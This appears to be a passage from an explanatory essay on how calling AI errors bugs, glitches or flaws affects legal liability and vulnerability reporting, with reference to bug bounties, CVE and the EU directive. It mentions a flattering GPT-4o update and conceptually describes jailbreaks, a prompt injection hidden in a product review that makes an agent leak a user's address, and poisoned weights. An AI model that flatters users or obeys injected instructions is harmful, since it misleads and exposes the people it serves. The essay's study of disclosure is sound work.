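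### Errors that nobody answers for

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, explains her earlier argument and extends it to machine learning. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that we blame people for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. She used "bug" for mistakes in modelling, design and coding, which software developers described as "natural hazards of any substantial system". If bugs are natural hazards, like storms, nobody acted faultily, so nobody is to blame.

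She thought three other things had a similar effect: many people contribute to a system, people blame the computer itself, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it. All of this makes it easy to call a failure a bug without looking for other causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes the case of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The word "bug" describes the errors in its software but not the other problems. The manufacturer had tested the software badly, exaggerated its reliability and failed to investigate accident reports properly, and one operator had become so used to cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them.

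What people regard as inevitable can change. When programmers get a tool that catches a certain kind of mistake, leaving that mistake in a program begins to look negligent. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning also makes errors seem more inevitable, because nobody expects a perfect model. If a model gets everything right, engineers usually suspect that it has fitted its training examples too closely and will do badly on new ones. Many experts would therefore call misclassification a feature of machine learning, not a bug. Developers can still excuse it as inevitable under either name.

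Their example is a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can say that they expected some errors, including the one that harmed a particular patient. If it does much worse, they can call the poor performance a bug. Either explanation lets them avoid the question of who should answer for the harm.

There is a good reply to the first excuse. Suppose the system examines 10,000 people and is wrong about 600 of them. Nobody could have predicted which 600, but people chose to accept 94 percent accuracy, and they decided how to balance missed cancers against false alarms and whether a doctor should check the results. We tend to excuse people who couldn't have known that their actions would cause harm, but a developer who has published an error rate can't claim that. The developer isn't to blame for every error, just as a careful surgeon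 who knows that some operations will go wrong isn't to blame each time one does. But we can ask whether the developer took as much care as the surgeon.

Cooper and colleagues also give a more hopeful example. Many researchers came to expect developers to look for unfair discrimination by learned systems and correct it, and they designed training methods for that purpose. They could have treated such discrimination as an unavoidable result of biased data.

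### Products that don't work

A seller can also escape blame if its critics assume that the product works. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions a system in Michigan that falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Critics might call such a system opaque or unfair. Those are serious criticisms, but the seller can reply that fraud can't be caught without some unfairness. If the system doesn't reliably identify fraud, it has much less benefit to weigh against the harm.

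The researchers started with a database of more than 800 incidents and selected 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a technology described as AI or data-driven had failed and caused harm. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- *Impossible tasks.* Some researchers claimed to infer criminality from a person's face. There is nothing to repair in such a system, because faces don't contain the information.
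- *Engineering failures.* Idaho based a formula for disability assistance on data so bad that the people who made it had to discard two-thirds of the records.
- *Failures after deployment.* Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches, which made false matches more likely.
- *Communication failures.* Amazon promoted its facial recognition service with a confidence threshold of 80 or 85 percent, but when critics found false matches, it said that police should use 95 or 99 percent.

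Raji and colleagues think that calling these things failures makes existing law easier to use. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product even if the seller didn't intend to deceive. Sales of goods also normally carry an implied promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. A buyer who shows that a product doesn't do its job can use these rules without having to settle what makes an algorithm fair.

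They extend the criticism to people who worry about misaligned or extremely capable AI, since a system has to work before it can work too well. This is a fair warning that sellers benefit when critics exaggerate their products' powers, but it doesn't apply to all misalignment. The GPT-4o update that flattered people was a capable model and could give candid answers, but it was a poor product for someone who needed honest advice.

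It is also harder to tell whether a general-purpose assistant works than whether a fraud detector does. Raji and colleagues accept that functionality has no perfect definition, because a seller can promise too little and users can expect too much. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints their list under "Risks from malfunctions" and attributes such risks largely to misunderstandings about what products can do. If the shop advertises its assistant as an expert on returns, the customer is hardly to blame for believing the assistant's answer of "sixty days".

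### Glitch or bug?

Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor at New York University who wrote *More than a Glitch*, objects to the word "glitch". She said in Undark's *Why AI Needs to Be Calibrated for Bias* (2023) that when technology reinforces inequality, people tend to call it a glitch, "a temporary blip that is easily fixed in the code". One of her examples is Google software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. People treated this as a strange accident that nobody could have foreseen, though similar things kept happening. *Wired* reported in 2018 that Google had dealt with the problem by preventing the software from using the label "gorilla" at all. This removed the insulting label but didn't make the software any better at recognising Black people.

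In the passage that digitalundivided quotes, Broussard contrasts glitches with bugs, which she calls significant problems that deserve attention. Nissenbaum, however, saw "bug" as an excuse. This difference is a reason to doubt that the word always makes people more forgiving or always makes them less so. Both writers object to the suggestion that a harm was a one-off or an accident of nature, which people can make with either "glitch" or "bug".

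Sometimes neither "glitch" nor "bug" fits. American Scientist's review of Broussard's book describes how the National Football League used race to calculate payments to players with brain injuries, so that Black players received thousands of dollars less. A program that includes race because someone told it to is following its instructions. Either word would make the people who chose the formula seem less responsible than they were.

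### The same system under ten names

These arguments depend on words affecting people's judgements. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) with two online experiments, mostly on people in the United Kingdom. In the first, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of the system, and rated what the term referred to on six properties.

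| Property | Variation in ratings explained by the term | How "artificial intelligence" compared |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 44% | Less than "computer program", more than "robot" |
| Tangible | 36% | Less than "computer", more than "algorithm" |
| Competent | 18% | More than "algorithm" or "sophisticated statistical model" |
| Controllable | 14% | Less than "computer", "computer program" or "robot" |
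| Human-like | 14% | More than most other terms |
| Complex | 11% | More than "computer" or "automated system" |

The largest effects are unsurprising, since a computer is easier to picture than an algorithm. The result for controllability is more relevant to responsibility. If people think that humans have less control over "artificial intelligence" than over a "computer program", a supplier that uses the first term may find it easier to say that events were beyond its control. The experiment didn't test this possibility.

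The same people also judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. Their answers varied greatly by task but not significantly by term. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison with a human may have led people to treat every term as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system told him which machine part to check. In the other, it judged his performance from recordings of his customer calls. The story used one of six terms for the system or replaced it with a human manager. People then rated fairness and trust from 1 to 7 and answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether the procedure was free of bias.

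People rated the decision as fairer when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two, and "robot", more than "artificial intelligence". The terms made no significant difference to ratings of procedural justice. The paper presents the fairness and trust differences as overall effects, but the analysis used the story about customer calls as its baseline, so they strictly apply only to that story. "Sophisticated statistical model" received the best ratings in that story but the worst in the one about machine parts.

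The experiment partly repeated an earlier one by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm that assigned work and their trust in a manager who did. Langer and colleagues got the same result with the terms "computer program" and "robot". With the other four terms, including Lee's own "algorithm", people trusted the system significantly less than the manager. The researchers conclude that the choice of term could determine whether a study confirms or contradicts an earlier one. The warning is reasonable, but this part of the experiment had only about 45 people for each description. With groups that small, one term can easily reach statistical significance and another just miss it, even if there is no real difference between them.

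### Human-like descriptions and blame

Later experiments suggest that human-like wording has smaller and less consistent effects than its critics might expect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some of which used human-like terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust products described in those terms, and the kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording alone.

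Michelle Cohn and colleagues, in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), had 2,165 people in the United States use a simulated language model that referred to itself as either "I" or "the system". Some people only read the answers, and others also heard them. Adding a voice led people to rate the information as more accurate, but "I" had this effect in only one of the contexts tested. The supplier of the kettle assistant might therefore change customers' trust more by giving it a voice than by changing how it refers to itself.

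Trust before an error is different from blame after one. Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) reports three studies in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI system were more likely to blame it for moral wrongs. An earlier study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues concerned a portrait that artists had made with AI and sold for $432,000. It found that describing the AI as an agent instead of a tool changed how people divided responsibility among the humans involved.

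This gives some support to Nissenbaum's concern about blaming the computer. But a customer can blame the assistant more without blaming the shop any less, so an experiment has to measure both.

Short stories like the one about Chris are good for testing the effect of a single word. Because the researchers assign the word at random and keep the rest of the story the same, a reliable difference in readers' judgements must come from the word. But these readers have little other information, and they lose nothing if the system is wrong. A customer who has lost £40 on a kettle already knows a lot about the assistant, and an engineer, a regulator or a judge can ask for evidence. The word may affect their judgements much less.

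None of these experiments compared "bug" with "hallucination" or "misalignment". A researcher could test this by telling several hundred people about the customer who lost £40, varying only whether the supplier calls the error a bug, a hallucination or a wrong answer. The researcher would then ask how responsible the supplier, the shop and the customer each were, and whether the shop should pay. Some participants could also be told that the supplier knew such errors were likely. If that fact changed their answers much more than the word did, critics would do better to publicise what suppliers know than to argue about vocabulary.

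### A chatbot's promise and an airline's bill

A dispute much like the kettle case reached a tribunal in British Columbia in 2024. A chatbot on Air Canada's website had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his journey. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow this. When Moffatt asked for the money, the airline denied that it was liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had been negligent, and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

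Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him reasonable care, that the information the chatbot gave him was false, and that he had relied on it and lost money. The tribunal could decide the case without a theory of what chatbots are, and without Moffatt showing whether the false answer came from a model's weights, a prompt or an outdated document.

### Is an app a product?

Product liability law lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product that injures them, even if they didn't buy it, so it matters whether software is a product. Raji and colleagues wrote in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict in the United States. Courts associated products with physical things, and they usually left purely financial losses to contract law. Software's complexity was also a difficulty, because courts often ask whether more testing would have been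 reasonable, and no amount of testing can guarantee that a complicated program has no bugs.

One question in *Garcia v Character Technologies* was whether a chatbot app is a product. The app, Character.AI, lets people converse with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker after her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily, died by suicide in 2024. Her complaints included that the app didn't properly check users' ages and that its characters presented themselves as real people. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando, Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app itself rather than from the ideas or expressions in it.

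The judge was deciding only whether the case could continue, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual claims were true. She didn't find that the app was defective or that it had caused the death. Her ruling, as that of a single federal trial judge, also doesn't bind other courts. In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants, who included Google, told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

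An age check is clearly part of the app rather than an expression in it, since programmers can add one without changing the model's weights. A character's replies are harder to classify, because producing them is the main thing the app does.

### A defect without a coding fault

The European Union has settled part of the question in its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which expressly includes software in its definition of a product and names AI systems as an example in its explanatory recitals. The directive covers software whether it runs on a device or is used over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date. A court applying the directive won't need to decide whether weights are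 instructions, as British judges did when they classified a neural network for patent purposes.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the maker presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A product can therefore be defective even if it matches its specification, as with a heater built exactly to a dangerous specification.

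Suppose a customer asks the kettle assistant how to remove limescale, and it recommends mixing vinegar with bleach. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which puts her in hospital. An engineer may find that the inference code ran correctly and the weights were intact. A court could still find the assistant defective, because people are entitled to expect household advice from a shop to be safe. The recitals also address the objection that nobody wrote the behaviour. They state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

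The customer normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if she shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. It can also make presumptions in her favour if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely. So she might not have to find a fault in a model's billions of weights. American courts have a similar malfunction doctrine, which allows circumstantial evidence of a defect when a product fails to do what it was obviously meant to do. Raji and colleagues thought this doctrine could apply to AI.

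"Everyone knows that models make mistakes" may even be a bad defence under the directive. In most cases, a manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A supplier that has been telling customers that false answers are inevitable will find this hard to argue. It would do better to argue that properly warned people aren't entitled to expect perfect advice, although a general warning at the bottom of a web page may not be enough for advice about dangerous chemicals.

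The legal idea of a defect is also narrower than the everyday one. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for things used only for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so a customer who only lost money because of "sixty days" would need to rely on another law, as Moffatt did. A product doesn't become defective merely because a better one exists, though it can begin to misfunction by Floridi and colleagues' test.

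How courts will treat bad advice is still uncertain. Under the directive's recitals, information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the false advice didn't make the printed newspaper a defective product.

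A supplier could argue that its assistant's advice about bleach is also information. The customer could answer that the newspaper only published a columnist's advice, whereas the assistant produced its own, and that people expect the software to give safe answers. Her argument seems stronger, because otherwise the directive would cover AI systems but exclude much of the harm a chat assistant can cause.

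## How does the name given to a problem affect who is told of it and whether it is fixed?

A customer who notices a problem with the kettle assistant has to decide for herself what kind of problem it is before she reports it, because companies and public bodies accept different kinds of report. If the problem injures her, she can instead let a court decide whether the assistant was defective.

Suppose a user asks the assistant for a bedtime story about a chemist, and the chemist in the story gives working instructions for making a poisonous gas. The model's developer forbids this output, and the assistant would have refused a direct request. The user has accidentally found a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets round a model's restrictions. The story hasn't hurt anyone, but she would like somebody to fix the problem.

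### One report, five places to send it

The shop can switch the assistant off, but retraining the model is up to its developer. If the developer is OpenAI, she might try a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI runs one for security through the company Bugcrowd, and in March 2026 it opened another for safety (OpenAI, 2026). It also has a feedback form for model behaviour. Outside the company, she could write to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems, or complain to a regulator under the European Union's AI Act.

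| Channel | Does it cover the chemist story? | Reward | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security bounty | No, unless the output also causes a security problem that OpenAI can verify | From $200 to at least $20,000 | Fix confirmed vulnerabilities "in a timely manner", by its own promise |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | No, because jailbreaks are out of scope | Up to $7,500 | Assess the report, with no announced deadline for a fix |
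| OpenAI's feedback form | Yes | None | Nothing definite, though OpenAI says its researchers can use such reports to improve the model |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, as a hazard | None | Nothing |
| Regulator under the EU AI Act | Only as a complaint that someone has broken the Act | None | Investigate and correct serious incidents, if the system is high-risk |

OpenAI promises a timely repair only for security vulnerabilities, and the customer hasn't found one. It also offers larger rewards for reporting them. The news site DIGIT gives the security bounty's maximum as $100,000, while SecurityWeek reports that the safety bounty pays $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with recommended remedies. The customer is unlikely to know what remedy to recommend.

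Many other companies would give her less choice. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, not counting those that merely put a chatbot on their website, as the shop has. They found that 36 percent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 companies, or 18 percent, mentioned AI problems in their policies. The researchers then looked at how often policies included particular kinds of problem:

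| Kind of problem | How often it was in scope |
|---|---|
| Breach of a traditional security goal, such as keeping data secret | 91% |
| Model extraction (stealing a model or copying its behaviour) | 90% |
| Adversarial examples | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

These can't be percentages of all 264 companies, since so few of them mentioned AI, and a company that writes about hallucinations may do so mainly to exclude them. Even so, the problems near the top of the ranking are the ones that most resemble an attack on someone's property or data. Whether the flaw lies in the weights or in ordinary code doesn't seem to determine what companies exclude, since adversarial examples exploit the patterns a network has learned and yet aren't near the bottom.

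Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 reported incidents involving these companies. Most of the incidents concerned the content of a model's output, while companies and academic researchers focused on technical vulnerabilities. The public therefore mostly encounters the kind of problem that bounties are least likely to cover.

### OpenAI's "discrete bugs"

OpenAI excluded model behaviour from its first bug bounty, announced in April 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). A Bugcrowd post, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023) the same day, explained that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and that dealing with them often takes substantial research and a broader approach. OpenAI kept this explanation in its security rules, where its examples of such issues include getting the model to say bad things or write malicious code.

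*AI safety bounties* (2023), a research report, suggested that paying people to find safety problems in AI was worth a trial at $50,000 to $500,000 per programme, although it expected less success than bounties have had in cybersecurity. OpenAI began paying for some jailbreaks two years later. In its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), approved researchers had to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5 answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. The first to succeed would receive $25,000. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had turned these contests into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

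A contest like this pays for a definite result, a single prompt that gets the model to answer ten particular questions. Anyone can check whether a prompt does this, even though nobody can list every way of getting a model to misbehave. OpenAI can define what counts as finding a problem this way without knowing what would count as fixing it, and the repair may be as difficult as before.

OpenAI's public safety bounty of March 2026 covers problems that aren't security vulnerabilities but could cause real harm. One example is prompt injection against an agent. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in a kettle review, and when another customer asks her agent to compare reviews, it sends her address to the stranger. OpenAI may pay for a report of this if the trick works at least half the time. For harmful flaws outside the listed categories, it decides case by case, looking for "actionable,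 discrete remediation steps". In three years OpenAI had changed the programme's name from "security" to "safety", but it still preferred problems that somebody knew how to fix.

### Google's reasons

In October 2023, Google published criteria for reporting AI bugs as part of an existing programme for "abuse" of its products (Google, 2023). Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* state that a security vulnerability "requires a fix", whereas abuse risks are "often inherent to product features". For example, letting people import their contacts into an app is useful, but a spammer could use the feature to look up millions of people. Google would normally limit how many contacts a user can look up in a given time rather than remove the feature. Under these rules, an outsider could earn up to $13,337 for reporting an abuse risk.

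Google was therefore willing to pay for problems that it didn't expect to eliminate. It nevertheless excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations in a person's own session, and directed people to a separate channel for complaints about content. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, published in 2024, gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks:

- They usually affect only the session of the person who tries them, which makes the harm to users hard to judge.
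- It is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are duplicates, and Google pays only the first person to report a bug.
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so removing them all may be impossible.

Google also pays for reports of abuse risks that it can only limit, which weakens the last of these. The difficulty with duplicates is more serious. Suppose another customer gets the same recipe by asking for a play about a plumber. In ordinary software, an engineer could call the two reports duplicates if one repair would fix both. With a model, the developer may not know whether training against the prompt about a chemist also works against the one about a plumber until it has tried. If the developer paid for every variation, someone could collect many payments by changing only the profession.

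Whether a problem affects only the user's own session seems to explain most of Google's decisions. Google excluded jailbreaks that users perform in their own sessions, but included prompt injections that secretly change a victim's account. Both make a model respond to text in a way its developer didn't want, and the flaw in the weights may be much the same, but the prompt injection harms someone other than the person who wrote it.

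Reports can also be hard to check. Google's staff found that even a clear video of bad behaviour might not be enough to reproduce it, because models change and the same input can produce different output. If the chemist story works once in a hundred attempts, someone who tries it 50 times has about a 60 percent chance of never seeing the recipe. Getting that chance down to 5 percent takes about 300 attempts. If a trick works half the time, as OpenAI's rule for hijacked agents requires, five attempts bring the chance of missing it below 5 percent.

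In October 2025 Google moved AI problems into a separate bug bounty programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the change made scope and rewards clearer to researchers. Bonuses could raise the highest reward for reporting an attack on a victim's account or data to $30,000. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, jailbreaks and alignment issues stayed out of scope because Google didn't consider a vulnerability programme "the right format for addressing content-related issues". TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google still wanted people to report these issues, but through each product's feedback function.

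SecurityWeek lists prompt injections as excluded, but TechRadar lists them as covered. The most likely explanation is that Google pays according to what an attack does to the victim, so whether a prompt injection qualifies depends on its effect.

### Does a model get a number?

Security engineers also use a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Each entry gives a vulnerability a number and a description, so that a supplier, a customer and a government agency can be sure they are discussing the same one. A CVE number doesn't require anyone to fix the vulnerability, but many companies use the catalogue to decide what to update.

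The rules of the CVE catalogue allow it to include AI vulnerabilities. At a workshop in 2024, the CVE Program (2024) presented new rules that don't depend on the type of technology, and the workshop notes include the comment "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" But the people who run the catalogue have mostly looked for vulnerabilities in the software around a model. According to the CVE Board's minutes from October 2025 (CVE Board, 2025), a working group drafting guidance on AI products believed that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves.

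CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private discussion on GitLab, a service that programmers use to store code and discuss problems with it. The vulnerability entry assigns the problem to GitLab's software and lists the affected versions, so a company that runs its own copy can tell whether it needs to update without knowing what was happening in the model's weights.

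*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, by the chipmaker NVIDIA, defends this practice by comparing a model to a database. If a website passes a stranger's commands straight to its database, the database may return private records while working as intended, and the flaw is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a model which produces forbidden output is likewise "performing inference as designed", and that the application should have controlled access or detected the malicious request. It also argues that a CVE entry for the model would add nothing useful, because every model is open to attacks of this kind.

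The comparison works for GitLab but is less convincing for the chemist story. A database is supposed to carry out commands, and its makers can say exactly what each one should do. But the model's developer trained it to refuse recipes for poisonous gas. The inference code ran correctly, but the developer did not design the model to give that answer.

NVIDIA's better argument is that a catalogue entry should help a customer identify the problem and act on it, and "this model can be jailbroken" does neither. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for weights that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger sets off bad behaviour. A customer could check whether she has the poisoned file and replace it. So, at least in principle, weights can have a catalogued vulnerability if there is a good copy to replace them with.

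OpenAI (2025) has a similar policy. The company can issue CVE numbers for its own products but excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behaviour. It also generally issues no number for a problem on its own servers, presumably because customers have nothing to install. Many of those server problems are ordinary bugs, so leaving a problem out of CVE doesn't show that the company denies it is a bug or won't fix it.

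Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities their models find in certain software. A flaw that a model finds in somebody else's program can therefore get into the CVE catalogue more easily than the model's own bad behaviour.

### A wider word

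Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that outsiders should be able to report any "flaw" in a general-purpose AI system without having to choose between these categories. They also called for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and a way of passing a report to every developer it concerns.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a working system in *FLARE-AI*. They define a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a violation. They define both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as "a set of conditions that may lead to an incident", but safety engineers commonly use the first term and security professionals the second, and a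 customer reporting a problem can't be expected to know which one applies.

The chemist story clearly describes a flaw by this definition, because the developer has a policy against such recipes. The kettle assistant's "sixty days" is probably one too, since the shop presumably has at least an implicit policy against misinforming customers. But implicit policies are easy to dispute. If the assistant praises every kettle, people may disagree about whether it is being dishonest or polite.

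Longpre and colleagues studied twelve ways of reporting AI problems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, and only three of the twelve accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between 7 fields, for OpenAI's security bounty, and 53, for a database run by the research organisation MITRE. To identify the model, most forms collected only its name, though developers also needed to know its version and how the person had reached it. In the kettle case, the customer may not know any of this, because the shop's web page probably gives the assistant its own name, such as Polly, instead of naming the model.

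Recipients also don't share reports with other companies by default, even though some jailbreaks work on models from several developers. If the chemist story worked on five companies' models, the customer would have to find and complete five forms. With FLARE-AI, she could answer one set of questions and choose which developers and databases should receive the report. The form has six required fields and accepts reports of flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents.

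FLARE-AI still uses the old categories. Its first questions classify the problem, and the customer's answers determine what she sees next and where the report can go. This moves most of the work of naming the problem from the customer to the people who designed the form, who are better at it. The right people are then more likely to hear about a flaw, but a developer that receives the report still decides whether to act.

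### Malfunctions and serious incidents

Governments sort cases for other purposes, and their categories are broader than those of the bounties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. "Malfunctions" covers both unreliable output, such as the assistant's mistake about a returns limit, and loss of control, a possible catastrophe in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control.

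This grouping separates intended harm from unintended harm, which is reasonable in a survey of risks but less helpful for choosing a repair. It counts as malicious use if someone tells the assistant the chemist story to get the recipe, and as a malfunction if the assistant puts the same recipe into an innocent child's story, but the same further training might prevent both.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because the definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, a company can't avoid it by arguing that its model worked as designed.

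Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities, normally within 15 days, then investigate it and take corrective action. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. A shop's AI assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk, but the model behind it may be one of those general-purpose models.

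If somebody used the chemist's recipe and died, the story could become part of a serious incident, whatever anyone called it. Until then, the customer has found something that the developer forbids but that isn't a security vulnerability and has harmed nobody. Problems like this get the least attention under every set of rules, although they are easiest to deal with before anyone is harmed.

### Did the word decide the remedy?

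The decision not to call jailbreaks bugs does not determine how developers treat them, since developers treat some jailbreaks differently from others. OpenAI will pay nothing for the chemist story, but it runs a contest that pays up to $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards. Neither jailbreak is easy to repair, but the contest covers a much worse possible harm, and OpenAI can check a winning entry and limit what it pays.

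A problem can also be fixed without being called a bug. The GPT-4o update's flattery would not have qualified for OpenAI's bug bounty, but the company still withdrew the update within days. It had an earlier version to go back to, which appears to have mattered more than how the problem was classified.

Google's figures give weaker support to the same conclusion. In the first year of its AI bounty, Google received over 140 reports, and about one in six led its product teams to act, a rate similar to that of its other bounty programmes. So Google didn't treat the AI problems it accepted into the programme as hopeless. But it had already excluded those it thought hardest to fix, so the figures can't show what would have happened if it had accepted jailbreaks.

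Cost may also explain why companies chose these words. A company that promises at least $200 for each new jailbreak and receives 10,000 variations on the chemist story owes at least $2 million, so it has good reason to decide that bounties shouldn't cover jailbreaks. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that OpenAI might define problems narrowly to limit payments. It offers no proof, but points out that outsiders can't check because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it has accepted or why. The 2023 explanation about discrete bugs could be both an honest description of a technical difficulty and a convenient way to save money.

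The name still matters, mainly because it affects who hears about a problem and who is expected to work on it. A security report goes to people who have promised to respond, while a feedback form may go to people who read thousands of complaints looking for patterns. According to Longpre and colleagues, confusion about where to report is one reason many jailbreaks end up on social media, where the developer may see them, but so may anyone who wants to use them.

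Saying that a flaw belongs to the application can also shift the work from one company to another. If people accept NVIDIA's account of the chemist story, the shop should add a filter to catch such recipes, and so should every other business that uses the model. The developer might have fixed the problem for all of them by retraining the model once. But the shop can install a filter right away, without waiting for a developer that may have other priorities.

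The name matters least when a repair takes little work. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that engineers can spend longer debating whether attackers could exploit a vulnerability than it would take to fix it. He advised simply fixing it, but he was talking about ordinary software. That advice doesn't work for jailbreaks while repairing one means training the model further, testing it again and risking damage to its other behaviour. A company then has to choose which problems deserve the effort, and the category a report is filed under can affect that choice.

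A developer could measure how much the name given to a problem affects whether it is fixed. It could take several hundred comparable reports of jailbreaks, send a random half to its security team and the rest to the staff who read the feedback form, and check after six months how many of the jailbreaks still worked. If far fewer of those sent to the security team still worked, the developer could repeat the trial with both teams given the same money and authority. If the gap disappeared, it would have been due to resources, but if it remained, that would be better evidence that the name itself mattered.
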